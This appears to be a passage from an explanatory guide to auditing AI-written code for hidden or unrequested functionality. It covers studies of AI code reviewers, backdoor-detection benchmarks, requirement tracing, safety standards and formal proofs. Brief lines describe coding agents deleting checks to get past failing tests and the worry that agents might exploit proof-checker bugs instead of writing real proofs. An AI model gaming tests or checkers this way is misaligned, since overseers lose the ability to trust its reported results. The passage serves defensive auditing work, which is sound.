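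Human reviewers notice a lot of clutter. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. They found that 75% of the defects did not affect what the software visibly did. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and change, as removing functionless code does. However, the 75% counts only defects that reviewers reported, and the number they missed was unknown.

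### AI reviewers and real security flaws

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes. Nearly all had accidentally introduced a security flaw into a widely used project, such as the Firefox browser. The models were given the change, its description and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw. To get credit, a model had to locate the flaw and explain its cause. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, judged the explanations.

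| Model | Flaws found | Flaws found by the first item reported | Minutes per change | Estimated cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | 12.6 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | 3.3 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | 20.8 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | 1.4 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | 5.5 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | 2.7 | $0.74 |
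| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | 2.7 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | 11.5 | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four models are not statistically significant. Even with these models, a developer who read only the first item in each report would have learned of about half the flaws.

The models found 73.1% of memory errors on average but only 51.5% of logic errors. The logic-error rate is the better guide for an auditor looking for hidden functions. For example, the free-delivery code in line 6 of the delivery-fee program is an unwanted rule and involves no memory error. The models also found about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when the cause was spread over five or more files.

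Other tests of AI reviewers give very different detection rates. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. Only an agent's top five comments counted. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest agents found only about a third of 584 known defects, and the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The three tests used different bugs, models and scoring rules, so no single detection rate applies to AI review in general.

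The gap between 79.6% and 64.2% suggests that the bugs human reviewers let through are also harder for AI reviewers. All three tests leave out flaws that nobody has discovered. These are especially likely to include latent code with a very rare trigger, so real detection rates for such code may be lower.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Suppose a reviewer rejects the delivery-fee program because it computes b and never uses it. The rejection is correct, but if the programmer only deletes line 2 and resubmits the program, line 6 will still be there.

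Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of this kind in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*. A pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) let users supply the identifier of a saved run. The program never checked that the run belonged to the user's project, so users could reach another project's data. An AI reviewer blocked the change, but because of an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the access flaw in place.

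The commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 10 of 12 changes containing previously undisclosed flaws in real projects, but it correctly explained and backed up only four of the flaws. Chen and colleagues' own reviewer, PRGuard, blocked and correctly explained 10. PRGuard's score is biased upwards because it had originally discovered these 12 flaws, but CodeRabbit's results show how misleading a count of blocked changes can be. Of 14 changes whose flaw was a missing check, each tool blocked nine, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the flaws.

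The same problem accounts for most of the misses in the 265-flaw test. In 68% of them, the model reported something in a file that held the flaw but described a different fault. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl let the program keep using memory after releasing it. All eight models reported a problem in that file, but four reported that the program never released the memory, and the three GPT models reported a logic error.

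An auditor should ask an AI reviewer for an input that triggers the suspected fault and run the program on it. If the program misbehaves as described, the reviewer's explanation is probably right. If it doesn't, the auditor should keep looking at that part of the code, because the reviewer may have found the right place but misunderstood it.

### False alarms

A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that objects to everything catches every fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports both rates for AI-written scientific code. The researchers planted 65 defects in copies of a software toolkit and prepared 69 changes without planted defects for comparison. Automatic checks stopped 18 defects, and the other 47 went to a reviewing model.

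The models tested as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects (66% to 98%) and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 clean changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects, 44 of them for the right reason, but also rejected the most clean changes (58%).

Suppose one change in 20 is defective and GPT-5.6 Sol reviews 1,000 changes at those rates. It would reject about 49 of the 50 defective ones and about 550 of the 950 clean ones, so only one rejection in 12 would involve a defect. Some of the other rejections would still be useful, because most of the objections to clean changes named real weaknesses, usually in the tests. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer that rejected none of 69 clean changes could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 4%.

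The test on 265 real flaws did not measure false alarms, but Yang and colleagues also gave the models a repaired version of each change. The top four models reported only 4 to 14% fewer problems per change after the repair. Someone has to read the remaining reports, though some may describe real faults that nobody has confirmed.

Running the code can produce far fewer false alarms. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) report that a fuzzing tool caught 90% of backdoored commits on average while flagging 0.2% of safe ones.

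### Backdoors in compiled programs

Sometimes an auditor has only a compiled program, which lacks the names and much of the structure of the original code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in such programs. The researchers planted backdoors in open-source network programs, compiled the programs, and gave the agents free tools for turning machine code back into something readable. In most tasks, the agent had to name the exact function that held the backdoor. The researchers considered the backdoors fairly easy for a skilled person to spot.

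In Quesma's benchmark *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. Across all the models, 28% of answers on clean programs reported a backdoor or other problem that did not exist, though rates varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs, while GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting found 46% and raised none. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a gap of three percentage points could come down to one task. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

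Two cases from this test are still useful to an auditor. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It listed the outside functions that each part of the program used, noticed one that runs system commands, and traced it to a function that took its command from an undocumented field in a web request. The model then checked that the main program called this function, which ruled out dead code.

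In a program that assigns network addresses, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the function with the backdoor and the system command it ran. The model classified this as probably a normal feature because the program has a legitimate reason to run scripts. It did not trace the command back to its source, a message that anyone on the network could send.

### Predicting which methods reviewers will delete

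Backdoor tests do not show whether reviewers can recognise unnecessary code. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) approached this question by looking at what developers removed. The study covered 1,664 Python pull requests written by AI agents and accepted by 197 projects. The agents originally proposed 12,343 new methods (the study's word for functions of any kind). Developers or agents deleted 323 of them, or 2.6%, before the projects merged the code.

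Most of the pull requests went through without revision. In the 397 that were revised, the deletion rate was 9.9%. Deletions of whole files accounted for 3.9 of those percentage points, and they may be weak evidence about the individual methods inside the files. Watanabe and colleagues therefore excluded these cases from the next step, which reduced the overall deletion rate to 1.6%.

They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which methods would be removed during review. It used 23 features of each method, such as its length, the number of words in its name and the number of other functions it called. They also asked GPT-4o, an older model, to make the same prediction from each method's code.

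| Predictor | Deleted methods caught (recall) | Flagged methods that were deleted (precision) | Correct predictions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 47.5% | 1.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| Classifier | 82.5% | 4.9% | 73.5% |

The last column is misleading. Since 98.4% of the methods survived, someone who predicted that every method would survive would be right 98.4% of the time without identifying any that didn't.

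The other two columns show how much reading the classifier could save:

```
share of methods flagged = recall × deletion rate / precision
                         = 0.825 × 1.6% / 4.9%
                         = about 27%
```

A reviewer who read only the flagged 27% of methods would see about four fifths of the methods that were later deleted, three times as many as in a random 27%. But only about one in 20 flagged methods was deleted, so the flag justifies reading a method but not removing it.

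An auditor who reads only the flagged 27% of methods will probably read more than 27% of the code, because the classifier relied mostly on size and deleted methods tended to be longer and to have longer names. The auditor also can't skip the unflagged methods, because a hidden function can sit in a short method.

GPT-4o did worse than random selection would have. It was wrong on 16.4% of methods, and the deleted methods it missed can account for only about 1.6 percentage points of that, so it must have flagged around 15% of all methods. Flagging 15% at random would have caught about 15% of the deleted methods, but GPT-4o caught only 2.6%.

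Watanabe and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o confused well-written code with needed code. They give one example, a short method that copied a list of records, converted a date in each and added a region. GPT-4o praised the method for its clear names and for leaving the original data unchanged, and predicted that it would survive, but developers deleted it. The explanation fits this case, but one example can't show why the model failed in general. GPT-4o also saw only the method, and no reader can tell from a method alone whether the rest of the project needs it. A current agent could search the project for callers, but the study did not test this.

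Deletion during review is also an imperfect sign that code was useless. Developers may delete a useful method because the requirements changed or they combined it with another method. Survival is even weaker evidence that a method was needed, since three quarters of the pull requests had no revisions and the study did not follow the code after merging. The 2.6% therefore doesn't measure how much of the agents' code was functionless.

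### When the reviewer is related to the author

A team that uses a model to write code may use the same model, or a closely related one, to review it. *The End of Code Review* warns that such a reviewer may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

There is good evidence that AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. In the 265-flaw test, 23 flaws were missed by all eight models. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would have been about 0.02% (the product of their miss rates), and the expected number of such flaws would have been 0.05. Some overlap is natural because some flaws are harder for every reviewer, but the overlap means that adding more reviewers soon stops helping. The three leading models, from three different companies, together found about nine in ten flaws. Adding the four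 weakest models to the top four raised the total by one flaw.

GPT-5.6 Sol found 56% of all the flaws in the test but only four of the 63 that its successor, GPT-6 Sol, missed. This could be because the two models share a blind spot, or just because the older one is weaker. The test used code from established projects, so it doesn't show how well a model reviews code written by its own family.

Evidence from practice is also inconclusive. In the Bun rewrite, copies of Claude reviewed code written by other copies, and both the reviewers and the tests missed the 19 known regressions. No other company's model reviewed the same changes, so there is no comparison. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests by AI agents and found that 69.6% of the confirmed fixes came from the same agent that had made the original change. Agents can evidently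 repair their own mistakes once the fault is known, but the figure does not show whether they would have found it themselves.

Using a reviewer from another developer is a sensible precaution, since it costs little and the top models found different flaws. *The End of Code Review* goes further and recommends requiring several independent agents to agree before approving a change. Requiring agreement makes false alarms more common. If three reviewers each independently reject 20% of clean changes, about half of all clean changes won't get unanimous approval.

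AI review is also weaker against deliberate manipulation than against honest mistakes.

### More code than people can read

Guides to code review commonly advise people to read around 200 lines at a time and to stop after about an hour. Even at 400 lines an hour, large AI-written programs take a very long time to read. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months:

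```
800,000 lines / 400 lines an hour = 2,000 hours
800,000 lines / 200 lines an hour = 4,000 hours
```

That is one to two years of full-time work for one person. To keep up with the agents, GitHub would have needed three to seven people reading full-time. Bun, with just over a million lines in 11 days, would have needed roughly 28 to 57 people reading eight hours a day.

In 2007, the security researcher Matt Blaze and seven colleagues, including Ka-Ping Yee, reviewed the code of the Sequoia voting system, which also had over 800,000 lines, in less than two months. Eight people working 40 hours a week for two months have about 2,800 hours in total. To read each line once in that time, they would have to read nearly 290 lines an hour, with no time left to test anything or write a report.

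Few projects can spare such a team, and the volume of code is growing quickly. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub figures showing that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. Much of the agents' code is already merged without a person reading it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

AI reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. Half the changes in the 265-flaw test had 173 lines or fewer, and the GitHub rebuild would divide into about 4,600 pieces of 173 lines. At Claude Opus 5.5's average time and cost per change, reviewing them all would take about 108 hours and cost about $2,000, and many copies of the model could work at once. But the model missed a quarter of the flaws in the test and would probably do worse on faults that span many pieces.

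Human reading time is best spent on selected code. Error handling, login and payment code deserve a person's attention whatever the tools report, because a missed fault there does the most damage. A change's history can help an auditor choose what else to read. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within a project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing such a fix. The number of commits is easy to check before reading. The agents studied date from 2025, so the exact numbers may not apply to current ones.

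## Checking code against its requirements

An auditor decides what to do with suspicious code by finding out which requirement it serves. For example, a solver can find that customer code 730114 makes delivery free, but only the client can say whether it should.

Requirement tracing means linking each piece of code to the stated requirement it serves. Tracing from code to requirements reveals code that nobody asked for, while tracing in the other direction reveals requests that nobody carried out and checks that an agent deleted to get past a failing test.

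### Sorting code by requirement

If code is needed to meet a requirement, the auditor checks whether the tests run it. Otherwise, the auditor checks whether the code could affect the output on any possible input, including untested ones.

| Does a requirement ask for the code? | What else the auditor finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The tests run it | Keep it |
| Yes | The tests don't run it | Add a test, or record why there isn't one |
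| No | It can't affect the output on any input | Remove it |
| No | It affects the output on some input | Investigate it |

Code belongs in the third row only if the auditor has an argument that covers every input. If nobody knows what the code does, it belongs in the last row, no matter how many tests pass when it is removed.

Lines 1 and 7 of the delivery-fee program implement the client's request for a fee of twice the weight, and the other lines don't correspond to any requirement.

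| Lines | Effect on the fee | How the auditor knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Nothing reads b | Remove |
| 3 and 4 | None as a pair | Adding 1 and subtracting 1 cancel out | Remove both together |
| 5 | None | No weight is above 10 and below 5 | Remove, after asking what it was for |
| 6 | Free delivery for one code | An order with code 730114 | Investigate |

Line 5 is worth asking about because unreachable code can be a failed attempt at something the client wanted. Perhaps parcels above 10 or below 5 were supposed to cost a flat 99, and the programmer typed "and" instead of "or". In that case, deleting the line would remove the only clue that a feature is missing.

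To investigate line 6, the auditor first checks the project's history for the change that added the line, who or what made that change, and which files the agent had read by then. If the client did promise one customer free delivery, someone adds the promise to the written requirements and writes a test for it. If the line is a leftover from testing, a programmer removes it. If nobody can explain it, the auditor should treat it as a possible attack.

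Some required code is hard to test. A routine that shuts the program down when memory fails may need a hardware fault to trigger it, so auditors may have to rely on a written reason for the code and a careful reading of it instead of a test. The first row also needs some care because tests can run a function without checking what it does, as with pseudo-tested methods.

Tracing also catches more when people link smaller pieces of code to requirements. Many projects link whole functions or files. The delivery-fee program is a single function that computes the fee, so one link to the fee requirement would cover all seven lines, and line 6 would count as traced. Linking every line separately would catch it but takes far more work. A reasonable compromise is to link functions to requirements and then check each branch inside them separately, since a condition such as `code == 730114` needs its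 own justification.

### When one model writes everything

Suppose an agent writes the delivery-fee program, and a manager then asks the same agent for a requirements document and tests. The agent reads line 6 and writes, "Orders with customer code 730114 are free." It adds a test that uses that customer code, and the test passes. Line 6 now has a requirement and a test, so it belongs in the first row of the table.

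The agent described the program accurately, so it need not have been dishonest. But the requirement came from the code, so the code was bound to satisfy it. Tracing is circular whenever the requirements, code and tests all have the same origin. It can show that they are consistent with each other, but not that any of them matches what the client wanted.

To avoid this circularity, every requirement needs a source outside the development work, such as a message from the client or a clause in a contract. The free-delivery requirement has no such source. Someone who has seen the requirements but not the code should write the tests. That person has no reason to try 730114, so a coverage report will show that the assignment in line 6 never ran.

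A second model, preferably from another developer, can do some of this work. It may still misread the request in the same way, as the interceptor programs showed, and then only the client can correct the mistake.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a large project with some of this independence. Agents are rewriting CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They test each rewritten function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A function counts only after an agent that did not write it accepts the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed.

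The comparison with real Python is probably the stronger safeguard, since neither agent wrote Python. But it shows only that the copy is faithful, and a faithful copy of the delivery-fee program would include line 6. Writing a proof helps an auditor because the writer has to spell out what happens in every odd case. The project produced 418 bug reports about Python along the way.

### How aviation handles untraced code

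Aviation has the most developed rules for this kind of audit. DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. It distinguishes three kinds of code that ordinary programmers might all call dead.

| Term | Meaning | What engineers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous code | Traces to no requirement | Remove it and assess what to verify again |
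| Dead code | Extraneous code that exists by mistake and can't run in any operating configuration | The same |
| Deactivated code | Traces to a requirement but, by design, never runs or runs only in some configurations | Keep it, and show that it can't run by accident or test it where it does run |

Line 5 is dead code in this sense. Lines 2, 3, 4 and 6 are extraneous but not dead, because they can run. A fee rule that the company switches on only in another country would be deactivated code.

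Engineers find much of this code through structural coverage analysis. They write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the program ran. If something did not run, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may be extraneous or deactivated, and the engineers have to work out which. A test written only to raise the coverage score by running line 6 would hide the fact that no requirement led there.

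The coverage required depends on how much harm a failure could do. Where a failure could be catastrophic (level A), tests must show that each condition can independently change the result of its decision. At level B, tests must make every decision come out both true and false, and at level C they must run every statement. Level D, for minor failures, has no coverage objective.

Requirement-based tests of the fee would expose lines 5 and 6 at levels A to C, because neither assignment would run. The tests would miss lines 2, 3 and 4, which run on every order, so reviewers would have to catch those by comparing the code with its requirements.

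An attacker could also avoid the branch. Suppose the program multiplied each fee by a number from a table. The number would be 1 for every customer code except 730114, where it would be 0. A single test would run the line that reads the table, and statement coverage would be complete. DO-178C has separate objectives for checking such data, but an auditor who looked only at the coverage report would miss the waiver.

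DO-178C also partly closes the loophole of an agent writing its own requirements. Developers often add what the standard calls derived requirements, which do not come from the higher-level ones. They must justify each derived requirement and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system. A requirement such as "Orders with code 730114 are free" would therefore need a justification. For software whose failure would be more serious, someone other than the developer must also carry out many of the checks.

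The standard has no special rules for code from language models, but its rules for tools apply. Engineers have to qualify a tool only if they rely on it to skip some of the verification of its output. For a code generator at level A, qualification is about as demanding as certifying the flight software. There is no obvious way to qualify a large language model, so in practice an airline supplier could use a coding agent but would save little verification work.

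### Cars, factories and medical devices

In the car industry, ISO 26262 requires evidence that software meets its requirements and some confidence that it has no unintended functionality. It recommends stronger coverage measures as the potential harm rises. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems in industry, also recommends tracing in both directions and measuring coverage, more strongly for more critical systems.

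MISRA C is a set of guidelines for the C programming language that began in the car industry and is now common in other fields. Directive 3.1 requires all code to be traceable to documented requirements. Rule 2.1 prohibits unreachable code, and Rule 2.2 prohibits dead code, which in MISRA C means an operation that runs but could be removed without changing the program's behaviour. That definition is almost the reverse of DO-178C's, so an auditor who reads "no dead code" in a report needs to know which standard's definition the writer used.

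MISRA C classifies both rules as undecidable, so a clean report from a checker doesn't prove that a program complies. Directive 3.1 is even harder to check automatically, because a tool can't determine compliance from the source code alone.

Medical device makers usually follow IEC 62304, which requires links between requirements, tests and the measures that control risks to patients, but sets no coverage target. The US Food and Drug Administration's long-standing guidance on software validation goes further and recommends tracing modules and functions back to the design and the risk analysis. Tracing at that level might still miss a single line like line 6.

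MITRE's catalogue gives auditors common names for what they find, though it imposes no duties. If the example program is translated into C, the catalogue and MISRA C together cover every suspicious line in it.

| Lines | MISRA C | MITRE's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rule 2.2, dead code | CWE-1164, irrelevant code |
| 3 and 4 | Rule 2.2, if the auditor treats them as a pair | CWE-1164, irrelevant code |
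| 5 | Rule 2.1, unreachable code | CWE-561, dead code |
| 6 | Directive 3.1, no requirement | CWE-912, hidden functionality |

A tool can often detect the first three without knowing what the program is for. Someone has to compare the program with its specification to recognise line 6 as hidden functionality, and that person can miss things, just as Pvote's reviewers could.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and guidance on AI

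The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the ways an attacker could get in, and test their products regularly.

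The Act puts these duties on the manufacturer whether a person or a model wrote the code. It does not require anyone to trace each line to a requirement. A company could therefore follow its procedures carefully and still ship line 6, because a vulnerability that nobody has noticed does not count as known. If the company ran the fee calculator only on its own website, the Act would probably not apply.

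The Act should help more with unrequested packages. Manufacturers must keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components, which an auditor can compare with what the project needs. But the list need only cover top-level components, so it may omit packages that other packages bring in.

Much of the recent guidance on AI and safety, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and the FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, deals with AI that runs inside the product rather than AI that writes its code. The Open Source Security Foundation's 2025 guide covers coding assistants. It suggests security instructions to give them and leaves responsibility for the code with the developer. It also suggests having the assistant criticise and improve its own work, which can remove ordinary mistakes but does not replace a requirement that comes from outside the assistant.

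### What a proof adds

A test checks a requirement on one input, while a proof can cover every input at once. For the delivery fee, the requirement is short enough to state in full:

```
for every weight w and every customer code c:
    fee(w, c) = 2 * w
```

A statement like this, precise enough for a computer to check, is a formal specification. To prove that the program meets it, a prover can split the customer codes into two cases. If c is not 730114, the program returns 2w as required. If c is 730114, the program returns 0, so the prover would have to show that 0 = 2w for every weight w. This is false unless w is 0, so the proof fails, and the failed case contains the trigger.

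The proof succeeds without line 6, even if lines 2 to 5 remain. A complete specification rules out unwanted effects, but it doesn't rule out functionless code, because that code can't change the fee.

The specification above covers only the returned fee, so it needs another clause saying that the program sends nothing. The specification also treats weights as whole numbers with no size limit. On a real machine, doubling a very large number can exceed the space available and wrap around to a wrong answer. Andrews and Zhang include this wrapping in their Lean copy of a Python function that counts the items in a range, because a proof about numbers with no size limit could miss a bug in that function.

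Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI should prove its code correct so that people don't have to review it. A language model may write nonsense, but a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step, and the model can try again. This is a good reason to trust the proof, but it doesn't help if the specification is wrong, because the checker will accept a valid proof that entering code 730114 always gives free delivery.

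Reviewers therefore still have work to do, but on a much shorter document. Drawing on experience at a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system.

Proved code can also fail because of bugs in the code around it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

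### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about everyday software were too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, and the researchers turned the expected result of each test into a claim about every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the claim is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in the language Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepted them.

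The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports around 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude patched bugs along the way, so for some libraries the guarantee covers the repaired version, not the one people may already have installed.

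These proofs are much stronger than any amount of fuzzing for the failures they cover. But they would not rule out line 6, because setting a fee to 0 doesn't crash the program, misuse memory or break an assertion. A delivery-fee program with line 6 could pass with a complete and correct proof. It would fail only if someone had put the requirement into the fuzz test, for instance with an assertion that the fee equals twice the weight. Turning tests into proofs extends each test to every input but doesn't add requirements the tests left out.

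A logic bug breaks a rule about how software should behave, often an unwritten one, and rarely causes a failure that automated tools can detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

The library proofs have other limits. They start from 239 entry points, about two per library, so they don't cover a function that none of these can reach. They also assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor, so a bug that depends on two orders arriving at the same moment could go undetected. OpenNET lists threading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when the program starts) and faulty hardware among the risks that the proofs leave out.

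The same project included stronger proofs, in which the specification described what the program should produce. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published description of the format. An unrequested change to the output would break that proof if the change violated the RFC.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. A formal description of existing software can itself be slightly wrong, and comparing it with the software on real inputs is a good way to find the errors.

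### One theorem, two lengths

Surplus code matters much less in a proof than in a program. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He and Claude had written the proof in Lean. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Five days later, Anthropic researchers working with Claude released a version with about 76,000 lines.

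A reader can know that the theorem is true without reading all 17 million lines, because two short files contain everything the proof claims and the rest only supports them. If the rest included a correct but unused proof that 7 is prime, deleting it would leave the theorem equally well supported. If that proof were wrong, Lean would reject it. A proved theorem also has no trigger that could activate hidden behavior, because it holds in every case it mentions.

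This holds only if the statement is the right one and the checker works. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked both within a day. They wrote a separate file containing only the standard statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. This ruled out the possibility that a changed definition somewhere in the 175,187 files had made the theorem easier to prove.

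A long proof could also hide an extra axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The volunteers also used more than one checker. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked, but built a checker with its own formal proof of correctness. That checker and several others accepted Alpöge's proof.

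Malicious code in an unused file could still attack the computer that builds the proof, because Lean files can run programs while they compile. The volunteers therefore ran the checkers on an exported copy that contained only the proof steps and could not run anything. Hidden code in the original files could not have affected those checks, but it could still have attacked any computer that compiled the files.

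Although the two lengths differ by more than 99%, most of the difference has a cause other than functionless code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that when volunteers deleted everything that the final theorem did not refer to, they could save at most about 8%, and even that version never compiled. The same analysis found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. Most of the other 93.4% builds mathematical tools that the argument needs.

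| Version | Lines, including comments and blanks | How people made it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | |
| Trimmed by volunteers | 13.7 million | Many small changes |
| Readable edition | 478,000 | Rewriting, with explanations |
| Compact edition | 113,000 | Rewriting for brevity |

The 76,000 figure leaves out comments and blank lines. Counted the same way as the original, the compact edition has 113,000 lines, so it is about 154 times shorter rather than 229 times.

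Luke Sernau, who led the rewriting, expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then repackaged the result. This exposed repetition across many files. Some parts needed new arguments. Most of the missing lines are therefore like the doubled "a = a + 1" in the first section, which has a shorter equivalent but can't just be deleted.

The share of functionless code could also be higher than 8%, because that figure counts only what the final theorem never refers to, much as Brameier's backward walk finds only structural introns. A lemma that the theorem uses may still contain removable steps. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that volunteers had cut the original by about a fifth before the readable edition replaced it, but does not say how much of that came from deletion alone.

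Small edits then stopped helping. By November 27, volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition, but it was still about 480,000 lines long. The number of declarations that the theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye compares this to being stuck in a local minimum, where no small change helps but a larger one would. A deletion test that removes one line at a time gets stuck in the same way.

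The original's length and sparse comments caused practical problems, though they didn't affect whether the theorem was true. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the new version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 processor cores. Mathematicians could also learn little from the original because only one file had comments.

The same reasoning applies to the 180 million lines of Rocq. Padding in those proofs can't weaken the guarantee for the 123 libraries. But an unrequested line in the libraries themselves is safe only if the proved property rules out everything harmful that the line could do.
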